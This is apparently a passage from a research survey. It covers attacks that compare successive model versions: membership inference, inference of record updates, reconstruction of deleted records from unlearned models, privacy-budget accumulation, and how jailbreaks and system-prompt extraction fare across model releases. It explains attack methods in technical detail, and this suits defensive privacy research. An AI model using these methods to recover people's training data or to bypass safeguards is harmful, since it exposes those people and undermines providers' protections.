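*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious doubt about inferring training data from probability gains. Chen, Du and colleagues examined 10 million tokens from a model fine-tuned on educational texts. The tokens whose probability rose most after fine-tuning were about as common in texts the model had never seen as in those it had trained on. A large gain mostly showed that a word belonged to the subject. The clearest evidence that the model had trained on a particular text came from tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than its base model did. The loss on these tokens was slightly smaller if the text had been in the training data.

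This fits the newsgroup results, in which invented sentences about the Middle East scored as well as real ones. The evidence from the planted phrases still holds, because a model would not produce "NASA used deadly carbon devices" just from learning about a subject in general. But a high differential score is weak evidence that a specific sentence was in the training data unless its wording is odd.

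To keep a few extreme tokens from deciding the outcome, the team slid short windows along each text and counted those in which the fine-tuned model predicted the text better than the base model, ignoring by how much. Across eleven datasets, this identified 14.6 per cent of training texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the strongest earlier method.

Anyone who wants only the topic of the fine-tuning data can use the large gains directly. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) feeds ordinary web text to both models, records the 100 tokens that gained most at each position and counts how often each one recurs. It recommends using the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may favour "cake" even in the middle of an unrelated sentence.

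Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 strange beliefs and then to hide them. One was that recipes get better marks if they contain chocolate. The recurring tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another belief. Together, the recurring tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Kocher and colleagues intend the method for auditors who want to know what a model has learned. A competitor could also use it to find out what a rival's new version had specialised in, but would not recover any of the training text.

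### What an outside customer can measure

These methods need more information than most commercial services now return. The tests for suspected texts require the log probability of every token in a text that the attacker supplies. OpenAI's chat service gives log probabilities only for its own answer, if at all. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, has an option that returns them for the supplied text. A company that serves its own fine-tuned model with vLLM and leaves this option on is therefore more exposed than a large provider. Li and Wang checked 14 services in 2025, and all but one returned, or planned to return, token probabilities for generated text.

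A list of the twenty most likely tokens would still help with part of the phrase search. In the three-token example, the second and third tokens have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.81 in the new version, so they would certainly be on the list. The first, at 0.002, probably would not. An attacker who could guess the opening word, as with "Turkey", might recover the rest of the phrase if the service continued the attacker's text instead of replying to it.

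An attacker who isn't shown probabilities can still estimate them by repeating a query and counting the answers. A rise from 0.02 to 0.52 would show up after about five requests to each version. Detecting the first token's rise from 0.001 to 0.002 would take about 12,000, and doing that at every step of the full search would take about 225 million. Withholding probabilities therefore makes it impractical to search for unknown phrases, but gives much less protection to a phrase whose beginning the attacker knows.

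Li and Wang suggest a compromise for providers that want to keep returning probabilities. The provider raises the top token's reported probability to a random value above the threshold that DDE uses to find uncertain points. Output stays the same when the model always picks the top token, and in most other settings the model's programming scores changed by less than 3 per cent. But the provider has to know the attacker's threshold, and the attacker could again get round the defence by sampling repeatedly.

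None of these studies looked for unknown phrases by comparing two successive versions of a commercial chat model. The best-placed attacker is still someone like the employee whose company email tool is built on a public model. That employee can get every probability from the base version and knows how colleagues tend to begin their sentences.

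## Following one person's record through updates and deletions

Some attackers target a particular person. For example, an insurer might have an applicant's medical record and want to know whether a hospital trained a diagnostic model on it. The insurer can send the record to the versions of the model before and after a revision, and judge whether the answers changed in the way they would if the hospital had trained on it.

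A simple average shows why seeing a second version matters. Suppose a clinic publishes the average age of its 99 patients, which is 40.0. One more patient joins, and the clinic publishes the new average, 40.3. The ages add up to 3,960 before and 4,030 after, so the new patient is 70, although neither average alone reveals much about anyone. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, prove that something similar holds for larger groups of new records. If each record has many more features than there are new records, an attacker with both averages can tell who joined, even when the dataset is so large that the second average alone reveals almost nothing.

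### Comparing a record's loss before and after

Real models are more complicated than averages, so Jagielski and colleagues work with the record's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the record's true label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label, so anyone who knows the label can calculate it from the API's answer. The attacker calculates the loss under both versions and combines the two numbers in one of two ways:

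ScoreDiff = loss after − loss before

ScoreRatio = (loss after + c) / (loss before + c)

The small constant c keeps the ratio stable when the earlier loss is close to zero. Suppose a revision raises the probability of one record's true label from 0.50 to 0.80, and of another's from 0.90 to 0.96. The first loss falls from 0.693 to 0.223 and the second from 0.105 to 0.041. The first record looks far more suspicious when measured by the difference in loss (−0.470 against −0.065), but the two look about equally suspicious when measured by the ratio (0.32 and 0.39, ignoring c).

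Whether the ratio or the difference is the better score depends on the model. Jagielski and colleagues analysed a very simple model that takes a single training step on a single new record. If its loss is the squared distance to the record, the step cuts the loss by a fixed proportion, so the ratio identifies the record perfectly. If its loss is the plain distance, the step cuts the loss by a fixed amount, so the difference identifies the record perfectly. In their experiments, the ratio usually worked better.

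The attacker also needs a threshold, and can find one by training a single shadow model, updating it with half of a set of spare records, and seeing which threshold best separates that half from the rest. The table gives the best accuracy with the ordinary loss. Half of the tested records were in the update set, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The owner continued training either on the new records only or on old and new records together.

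| Data and number of new records | New records only: latest version | New records only: both versions | All records: latest version | All records: both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, 10 | 53% | 72% | 52% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 | 53% | 68% | 59% | 63% |
| Shopping histories, 250 | 51% | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Film reviews, 10 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 58% |

The best attack on the clothing images did even better, at 79 per cent. Its score fell to 70 per cent with 320 new records instead of 10, because each record then has less influence on the revision.

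An accuracy of 63 per cent can understate the risk to some records, because it averages over those for which the attacker has good evidence and those for which there is hardly any. An attacker can choose to make claims only about the first kind. When Jagielski and colleagues named only the tenth of the CIFAR-10 records with the strongest scores, 85 per cent of those claims were right, even though the owner had trained on all the data. They found only 17 per cent of the update set this way, but anyone whose record is found is still exposed.

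For small updates, training on old and new records together usually leaks less than training on the new ones alone. For larger updates, it can leak more. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of new records from 250 to 8,000 cut the attack's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the owner trained on new records only, but by 2 points when the owner trained on both. An owner would have to run the attack on their own model to find the update size at which training on both starts to leak more.

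### Many updates and changing data

Someone who saves a model's answers across many versions can try to infer whether a record entered the training data and when. For a medical model, the timing may reveal roughly when a patient fell ill. Jagielski and colleagues built one attack for each question. The Back-Front attack tests whether the record was added by comparing only the first and last versions. The Delta attack estimates when by comparing each version with the next and assigning the record to an update in which its loss changed sharply.

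Naming the right update gets harder for the attack as the number of updates grows, but its advantage over guessing increases. On CIFAR-10, when the owner trained on new records only, the attack was fully right 50.8 per cent of the time with two updates and 38.1 per cent with eight, compared with 25 and 6.25 per cent for guessing. For the simpler question of whether a record was in any of the updates, the Delta attack did best on CIFAR-10 and the Back-Front attack did best on the shopping histories.

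Providers often retrain because the world has changed, and that change also affects the risk. To test this, the team trained a model to tell animals from vehicles and then changed which animals and vehicles it saw. In the hard case, cars replaced aeroplanes and birds replaced cats. In the easy case, trucks replaced cars and dogs replaced cats. When the model continued training on the new records, speeding up the hard change raised the attack's accuracy from 56 to 69 per cent, while speeding up the easy change lowered it from 69 to 56 per cent. A model that has to learn something unfamiliar probably fits the few new examples more closely.

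Jagielski and colleagues drew the records outside the update set from the same changed mixture as those inside it. Recognising a new subject would not have helped tell them apart, so the attack must have picked up something about the particular records. The experiment also answers the doubt that, when language models are compared, a large gain in probability may show only that a model has learned a new subject.

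### When one detail of a record changes

A provider may update a person's record, for example after a move or a marriage, without adding or removing anyone. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, assume that the attacker knows the rest of the record, including the label, and wants to know the new value of one attribute. The attacker queries the old and new versions of the model with each possible value and guesses the one for which confidence in the true label rose most. An attacker with only the new version guesses the value that gives the highest confidence in that label.

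They tried this on US census records and on loans from the company LendingClub. A small neural network used the census records to predict whether someone earned more than $90,000, and a logistic regression used the loan data to predict repayment. In each trial the owner changed one record and retrained the model from scratch. Marital status had five possible values and state of residence had 51.

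| Change to the record | Right guesses, new version only | Right guesses, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 12% | 32% |
| Married to separated | 51% | 43% |
| Unmarried to married | 6% | 38% |
| California to New York | 0% | 6% |
| California to South Dakota | 0% | 65% |
| Virginia to California | 0% | 1% |

The 51 per cent in the second row is less impressive than it looks. With only the new version, the attack answered "widowed" or "separated" for 77 per cent of the training records, although those two values make up 4 per cent of the census data. An attack that favours these answers will often be right about people who are separated. The two-version attack also favours rare values, though less strongly, which may explain part of its success with South Dakota and its failure with California. But rare values should also be easier to infer. Only 0.2 per cent of the loans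 came from South Dakota, so a single new one can noticeably change what the model has learned about that state.

A change to one person's record is easier to infer when many people make the same change at once. The attack's success rate for moves from California to New York rose from 6 per cent when one person moved to 48 per cent when 100 did.

Finding out whose record changed is harder. In a test with 1,000 married people, 100 of whom had since divorced, 20 of the attacker's 100 guesses were right, compared with 10 expected by chance. In a larger test with 27,403 people, the two-version attack found 35 per cent of the changed records and the one-version attack found 11 per cent. But the two-version attack also raised many more false alarms, and for each attack only about 13 per cent of the records it flagged had changed.

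In the neural-network experiments, Hui and colleagues also used the same random starting values for both versions, which a real provider might not do. The attack did worse when the starting values differed, though it still beat the attack on a single version.

### How a deletion exposes the deleted record

Deleting a person's record at their request, to protect their privacy, can help an attacker learn about them. An attacker who saved the old version's answers can compare them with those of the new version, which was trained on the same data without that record. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could tell a deleted record from one that had never been in the training data.

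To practise, the attacker trains a shadow model on their own data, deletes a record, retrains from scratch and queries both versions with the deleted record. They then query both versions with a record that neither has seen. After many repetitions, they train a classifier on the pairs of answers to distinguish deleted records from unseen ones. Chen and colleagues found that this classifier works best with the differences between the answers if the target model generalises well, and with both full sets of probabilities if the target has overfitted, meaning it does much better on its training records than on new ones.

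The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a deleted record scores higher than an unseen one. The middle column gives the results of an ordinary membership attack on the original version.

| Model and data | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, incomes | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, incomes | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| Logistic regression, New York check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
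| DenseNet image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet50 image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small image network, MNIST digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The first and third rows are the most troubling because an attacker with only the original version could do no better than guess whether someone was in the data. These people were at little risk until they asked for deletion. The digit model hardly leaked, perhaps because adding or removing one handwritten 7 makes no difference to it.

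The attack can still work if the attacker misses the very next version. With the check-in model, the AUC was at least 0.84 with fewer than ten other deletions between the attacker's two rounds of queries.

Deletion can also affect people whose records stay. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, sort records into three groups: deleted, retained and never seen. They use the probability of the true label in each version, and look at both the difference and the sum. Typical figures might be:

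| Record | Before | After | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| Retained | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.91 |
| Never seen | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 1.21 |

The difference identifies the deleted record, but the sum is needed to separate the other two. After deletion by retraining, an older single-version attack recognised 91 per cent of the retained CIFAR-10 records as training data, up from 80 per cent. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the model fitting the remaining records more closely after the deletion. The increase alone doesn't prove much, since an attack that flagged more records of every kind would also produce it. Chen and colleagues had found only a small effect on retained records, with an AUC below 0.6, but they had deleted just one record.

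The two studies also got conflicting results against a popular method of reducing the computation needed for deletion, so the method is not a dependable defence. The provider splits the data into parts, trains a small model on each and averages their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Chen and colleagues found that this weakened their attack, because averaging dilutes each record's influence. Fu and colleagues, however, had some of their best results against the same method, with a score of 95.6 per cent on one set of photographs (random guessing among three equal groups scores 33).

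### Recovering a deleted record from a linear regression

For the simplest models, an attacker can even calculate the deleted record without knowing in advance whose it was. In the earlier lender example, dividing the changes in the weights by the change in the bias recovered a new record because the lender had taken a single training step on it. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the one extra correction needed when the model is fully retrained.

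Linear regression predicts a number, such as an income, as a weighted sum of a person's features. Put the training records in the rows of a matrix X and the true incomes in a list Y. The weights β that minimise the squared error satisfy

X'X β = X'Y

where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix X'X records how large the features are and how they vary together. Now the provider deletes one person with features x and income y, and retrains. The deletion removes xx' from X'X, and xy from X'Y, so the new weights β* satisfy

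(X'X − xx') β* = X'Y − xy

Replacing X'Y with X'X β and rearranging gives

X'X (β − β*) = (y − x'β*) x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new version's error on the deleted person, so the right-hand side is a multiple of that person's record, x. The attacker multiplies the difference between the two sets of weights by X'X and gets the direction of x.

Suppose X'X is a diagonal matrix with the entries 100 and 50, the deleted record is (2, 1) and the new version's error on it is 5. The weights shift by 5 × (2/100, 1/50) = (0.1, 0.1). The shifts are equal even though the person's two features are not, because the first feature is larger across the dataset, which makes its weight harder to move. Multiplying the shifts by 100 and 50 gives (10, 5), which is proportional to the deleted record. Most regressions also include a constant feature that equals 1 for everybody. The same calculation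 gives 5 for that feature, and dividing (10, 5) by 5 recovers (2, 1) exactly.

The attacker doesn't know X'X, which depends on everyone's records, but can estimate it from a sample of similar people because its overall size cancels out in the last division. Bertran and colleagues tested this on census data from three US states, using half of the records as the private training set and the other half as the attacker's sample. They deleted one record at a time, retrained the model fully and recovered the deleted record almost perfectly. A strong membership attack on a single version of such a model had done hardly better than guessing.

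For other kinds of model, the equation holds only approximately. Reconstructions from logistic regressions were still accurate for many people's records, and those from simple image classifiers clearly resembled the deleted pictures. The method did worst against a support vector machine trained on transformed features, where it did about as well as a crude baseline that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

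The calculation needs the model's parameters, which customers of a hosted model don't normally see. This protects a linear model only weakly, because a customer can solve for its parameters with about one query per feature. Rounding is probably the bigger obstacle. In a model trained on 50,000 people, one deletion might change a weight only in the fifth or sixth decimal place, so an API that returned three decimals would hide the change.

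### Deleted text in language models

Retraining a model without the unwanted data has long been considered the safest way to delete it. Wu, Pang and colleagues tested this assumption on language models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025, first posted as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*). They trained each public base model further on a collection of texts, then started again from the base model and left out a tenth of the texts. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted passage and tried to recover the rest.

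The attack is the differential score in reverse, since it favours words whose probability fell. At each step it combines the two versions' log probabilities:

log q = log p(new) + w × [log p(old) − log p(new)]

When w is above 1, the formula moves beyond the old version, away from the new one. Suppose the old version gives one token a probability of 0.40 and another 0.30, and the new version gives them 0.40 and 0.10. The attack would choose the first token if it used only the old version. With w = 2, q is proportional to the square of the old probability divided by the new one, which is 0.40 for the first token and 0.90 for the second. The attack therefore chooses the second, because deletion made it less likely. To avoid producing nonsense, the attack also skips any token with an extremely low probability under the old version.

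The table shows how many deleted passages each method completed word for word.

| Deleted texts | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors' biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
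| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new versions had lost most of the text. In the larger model, most of what the attacker recovered came from the old version alone, and comparing the two versions added a few percentage points. The comparison helped most when the old version had learned the texts moderately well but had not memorized them.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 artificial patient records. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit recovered 14 per cent of the deleted records exactly using the old version alone, and 21 per cent using both the old and new versions.

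They suggest that an attacker could have saved the old version's probabilities before the deletion. This is harder than saving a classifier's answers, because the guided text depends on a new version that doesn't exist yet. The attacker would have to guess which continuations to record. The attack is more realistic if the provider keeps both snapshots available, or if the model is open and people have kept the old files.

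*TRACE* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know how a passage begins. It targets approximate unlearning, which changes the stored representation of every token in the deleted text and of no other tokens. An attacker with the parameters of both the old and new versions can therefore list the deleted words before working out their order. The attack then builds sentences from that list and keeps those that are probable under the old version but improbable under the new one.

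When the provider had deleted eight passages from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack reconstructed at least 90 per cent of them word for word with each of six unlearning methods. An attacker without the parameters has to search the whole vocabulary and needs full token probabilities from both versions. In a test on a smaller model, lacking the parameters cut exact reconstructions from 76 to 55 per cent. Those models had been trained on the texts several times, and the attack recovered much less when the texts had been repeated fewer times. *TRACE* also found that retraining without the texts protected them far better than adjusting the parameters, although the attack still reconstructed a few passages.

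An attacker can sometimes detect a deletion without access to an older version of the model. If a provider suppresses a topic by making the model refuse or give stock answers, those responses reveal the topic. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) uses them to reconstruct forgotten questions through ordinary API access. The method depends on the forgotten questions sharing names or sentence patterns with questions the model still answers.

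### Hiding one record among many

Providers can process many deletions together to make each one harder to isolate. In a linear regression, the attacker can then use the same algebra to recover only a weighted sum of the deleted records, which is much less useful than a single record. For Chen and colleagues' check-in model, deleting ten of 5,000 records at once lowered the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842.

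Batching doesn't always help, however. Fu and colleagues found that their attack on image networks worked better as the deleted share of the data grew from 0.1 to 40 per cent. This is probably because the randomness of retraining easily hides one record's effect on such a network, whereas a large deletion changes the model's answers noticeably. Batches also need to contain a mix of changes. When a hundred people all move from California to New York, their combined updates expose each of them, as the loan data showed.

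### Returning less information

Comparing versions reveals much less about a record when the model returns only labels. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if an attacker sees only whether each version classified a record correctly, access to the old version doesn't make an attack on new records more accurate. The proof assumes that the old version does equally well on the new records and on other unseen ones, and that the new version does better on the records it trained on. Chen and colleagues found that returning only labels lowered the attack's AUC for deleted records from above 0.9 to between 0.45 and 0.55. Returning only the highest probability gave little protection, with an AUC of about 0.95 for the check-in regression.

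Later work is less encouraging. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a more recent attack infers deletions from labels alone by querying both versions repeatedly with added noise. Fu and colleagues also compared several defences on a small image network trained on CINIC-10, a collection similar to CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack score (guessing: about 33%) | Model's accuracy on new images |
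|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 55.6% |
| Labels only | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 34.9% | 40.1% |

Labels helped less here because the undefended network classified every training image correctly but only 56 per cent of new ones. A wrong label was therefore strong evidence that an image was not in the training data. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, makes it harder for the network to memorise individual images. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on this dataset, but by nearly five on CIFAR-10.

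### How privacy loss adds up

Differential privacy was the only defence in that comparison that reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing. But the values of ε add up over the versions that include a record. If a patient's record is in ten successive versions, each trained with ε = 0.5, the bound on ε for someone who has queried all ten is 5.

Jagielski and colleagues give a formula for interpreting these numbers. If a record is as likely to be in the data as not, an attacker who claims that it is in the data can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. For one version with ε = 0.5, that limit is 62 per cent. For ten such versions, the total ε is 5 and the limit rises to 99.3 per cent, so it offers almost no protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the provider would have to train each version with ε = 0.05, and the extra noise would make each model less accurate.

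The sum is an upper limit, and real attacks may achieve much less, but comparing versions brings them closer to it. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that had continued training on new records with differential privacy, the leak they demonstrated was within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guaranteed limit. The usual gap for attacks on single models is a factor of 5 to 10.

*Cohere* (2023), which describes a system for managing these budgets, gives two exceptions to simple addition. First, more advanced formulas give tighter totals, especially when there are many small releases. A thousand releases at 0.01 add up to 10, but a standard formula limits the total to about 1.6 if one accepts a one-in-100,000 chance that the guarantee fails. Second, releases based on different people's records don't add up, and only the largest ε counts. A hospital that trained each month's version only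 on that month's new patients, and never went back to their records, would keep everybody at 0.5. Without differential privacy, however, training only on new records tends to expose small updates more.

*Continual and Sliding Window Release for Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2022) describes a method that keeps private base models built on older data and adds or removes updates as the period of interest moves forward. This limits the privacy loss from using the same records repeatedly.

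Deletion stops the sum from growing, provided that the provider retrains without the record. It can't reduce what earlier versions have already used up.

### What the law asks for

The GDPR's right to erasure applies only under certain conditions, such as when a person withdraws consent and there is no other legal ground for keeping the data. Chen and colleagues, who also cite California's consumer privacy act and Canada's PIPEDA, interpret the right as covering a record's influence on a model. This interpretation is common among researchers, but the GDPR's article doesn't mention trained models.

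The GDPR also requires erasure "without undue delay", and an organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done. A provider that held erasure requests long enough to build a large, mixed batch could breach that rule.

It is unclear whether any regulator has addressed the privacy risk of comparing versions. A company could satisfy any ordinary reading of the duty to erase by retraining without a person's record and withdrawing the old model, but someone who had saved the old model's answers could still compare them with the new model's and learn that the person had been in the data. Auditing compliance makes this harder to solve. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a difference between versions big enough to prove a deletion to an auditor is also big enough to reveal it to anyone else who can query both. An auditor would therefore need access to the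 old version after ordinary customers have lost it.

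## Attacks and user feedback that carry over to the next version

An attacker can use access to one version of a model to attack the next. They can save inputs that fooled the old version and try them on the new one. If the provider trains on users' ratings of the model's answers, an attacker can also change what the next version tells other users by rating answers dishonestly.

### Why an attack can outlive a revision

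The earlier lender example shows why most stored attacks survive a small revision. The old model had weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and the revision changed these to 1.8, −1 and 0.6. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose log-odds are above 0, and three fraudsters apply with falsified figures:

| Falsified features | Log-odds, old version | Log-odds, new version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
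| (0.4, 1.1) | 0.20 | 0.22 | Approved both times |
| (0.9, 2.25) | 0.05 | −0.03 | Approved, then rejected |
| (−0.4, −0.2) | −0.10 | 0.08 | Rejected, then approved |

The revision changes an applicant's log-odds by 0.1 minus 0.2 times the first feature, which is small for most applicants. A fraudulent application that the old version approved by a wide margin will therefore be approved again. The decision changes only for applications near the boundary, with some newly approved and others newly rejected.

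The same reasoning applies to large networks. Two versions usually share most of their training data and their architecture, and if the new version was made by continued training, it also starts from the old one's parameters. Their decision boundaries are therefore similar. Retraining from scratch removes only the shared starting parameters. Even separately trained models can share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how they represent text internally.

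### Holes that a revision reopens

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Flips happen even when the new version is better on average. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming tasks, each old version solved between 43 and 125, and its replacement failed 10 to 17 of those. None of the warning signs they tested, such as low confidence, predicted the flips for every task and update.

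In a security product, a negative flip can allow a previously blocked attack to succeed. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for cases where a detector misses malware that it caught before an update. This is a practical concern on Android because a few malware families dominate for years and new variants of them keep appearing.

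Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, were the first to count such flips for deliberately altered images. They ran a strong attack on the old model and a fresh one on the new model, starting from the same image. The image counted as a robustness negative flip if the old model withstood its attack and the new model did not. The count includes images that need a newly made attack to fool the new model, as well as any for which the attack that failed on the old model now works.

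One study took seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and treated each pair as an update. The attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3 per cent. Even when a more robust model replaced the old one, roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the 2,000 test images went from safe to vulnerable. In one pair, the share of images that an attack could get misclassified fell from 41.55 to 40.65 per cent even though 126 images had become vulnerable, because 144 others had become safe. The models differed in architecture and training method, so fewer images might become vulnerable between successive versions from one provider.

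Their remedy, RCAT, starts from the more robust new model and trains it further on attacked images. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

γ × (error on the attacked image) + α × (distance from the new model's original logits) + β × (distance from the old model's logits, if the old model was right)

The β term preserves what the old model could withstand. The table gives averages for the ten updates with the most robustness flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness.

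| Update method | Ordinary negative flips | Robustness negative flips | Images an attack can get misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 2.9% | 4.9% | 39.2% |
| Matching the old model on unaltered images only | 1.3% | 16.0% | 54.3% |
| RCAT | 1.9% | 4.7% | 39.5% |

RCAT reduced robustness flips by only 0.18 percentage points, so it hardly solves the problem. The middle row matters more for a provider because it shows that a method designed to prevent ordinary regressions more than tripled the number of newly vulnerable images. A provider who tested only on unaltered images would have thought this method the best of the three.

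Language models can lose protection in a similar way. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which tracks the security of model-written code across several releases, cites evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, more in some categories than in others. In three model families, the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle releases before narrowing, at least when each model had 50 attempts per task. A comparison of only the first and newest releases would not have shown the widening.

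### Known jailbreaks on newer versions

In the 2023 comparison of GPT versions, one jailbreak became much less effective against GPT-4 but stayed almost as effective against GPT-3.5. Later measurements are just as mixed. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues put a secret in each model's hidden instructions and tried to extract it with 16 types of attack, making about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot.

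| Model | Earliest snapshot | Next snapshot | Latest snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023) | 16.11% (January 2024) | – |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023) | 8.05% (June 2023) | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023) | 2.13% (January 2024) | 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024) | 0.10% (August 2024) | 0.20% (November 2024) |

Many of these differences are too small to be meaningful. GPT-4o's last two figures, for example, represent one and two successful attacks. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from about 46 successful attacks to 161 is too large to be chance, and a customer who moved to the newer snapshot would have become much easier to attack.

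Compression had large but inconsistent effects on the attacks' success rate. Storing each parameter of CodeLlama, a small open model, in two bits raised the rate from 18 to 70 per cent, while using eight bits lowered it to 14 per cent. In a different packaging of the same model, using eight bits raised the rate from 19 to 63 per cent.

Fixed, published attacks seem to lose effectiveness quickly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after one set of attack inputs became public, their success rate on GPT models fell to about 5 per cent, probably because of safety patches. *JailMeter* (2026) repeated eleven published methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that success generally declined in newer models, most clearly within a single family. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard collection of jailbreaks raised the overall rate of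 unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. But for three systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests, perhaps because their familiar wording made them easier to detect.

Attacks that adapt to the model's refusals stay effective for longer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried several kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

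| Model | Fixed disguises | One persuasive rewording | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 7.63% | 8.75% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least resistant. Repeated search succeeded more often than it had against Fable 5, partly because Fable 5.1 answered 76 per cent of the prompts, up from 56 per cent. Among answered prompts, the search's success rate rose from 9.7 to 12.1 per cent. The higher answer rate doesn't explain the increase for persuasion, whose success rate among answered prompts rose from 0.7 to 9.5 per cent. Franco also used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so it's uncertain exactly how much less resistant it was. However, the search's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent.

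An attack can still work after its inventors report it. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a method first tested in May 2026 and retested on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosure and further model updates. The method was much weaker by then but still succeeded on 36 to 38 per cent of one set of harmful requests, depending on the judge. The older attacks in the same test either failed or never got past the filter in front of the model.

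### Revision as a moving target

If a provider revises a model often enough, whatever an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Security engineers call this moving-target defence, and use it in networks, for example, by changing computers' addresses so that attack traffic goes to the wrong place. The argument for it is strong in principle, because a static defence gives attackers what *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls "the advantage of time". They can probe a fixed model for as long as they like, and an input that works once will keep working.

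*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) is a defence of this kind for image classifiers. It uses a pool of ten models to answer queries. To make each model, the defender slightly changes a base model's parameters at random, then retrains it on images altered differently for each model. Some models also train on adversarial images, and a detector sends suspicious inputs to those models. After 1,000 queries, the defender replaces the whole pool.

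To test the replacement step, the team found inputs that fooled the first pool and sent them to four later ones. About 87 per cent of the inputs stopped working on the MNIST digits, but only about 21 per cent did on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so an attacker could have reused nearly four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 inputs. The MNIST figure is based on few inputs, because the defended system classified about 98 per cent of attacked digits correctly. Amich and colleagues note that models made from one base tend to share weaknesses, and the successive versions of a commercial model often share a base too.

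*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that switching models stops attacks. Rashid and Such tested several such defences on Android and Windows malware, and their simulated attackers evaded them at high rates without knowing that the model was changing. The attackers practised on a varied group of substitute models and submitted only malware that fooled enough of them. A program that fools many different models will probably also fool whichever one the defender switches to. A hundred or fewer sample files could be enough to build useful substitutes. The researchers could also infer how some of the defences worked from the answers they received.

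Commercial providers revise their models much less often than once every thousand queries, so an attacker can retry a whole collection of stored inputs on the day of a release. If 50 out of 1,000 still work, that may be enough. The attacker can also keep using the old snapshot for as long as the provider keeps it available. Revising more often would give anyone trying to learn about the training data more pairs of versions to compare. On this evidence, revising a model protects fairly well against stored inputs but does little to stop an attacker who reuses a stored method.

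### Votes that teach the model something false

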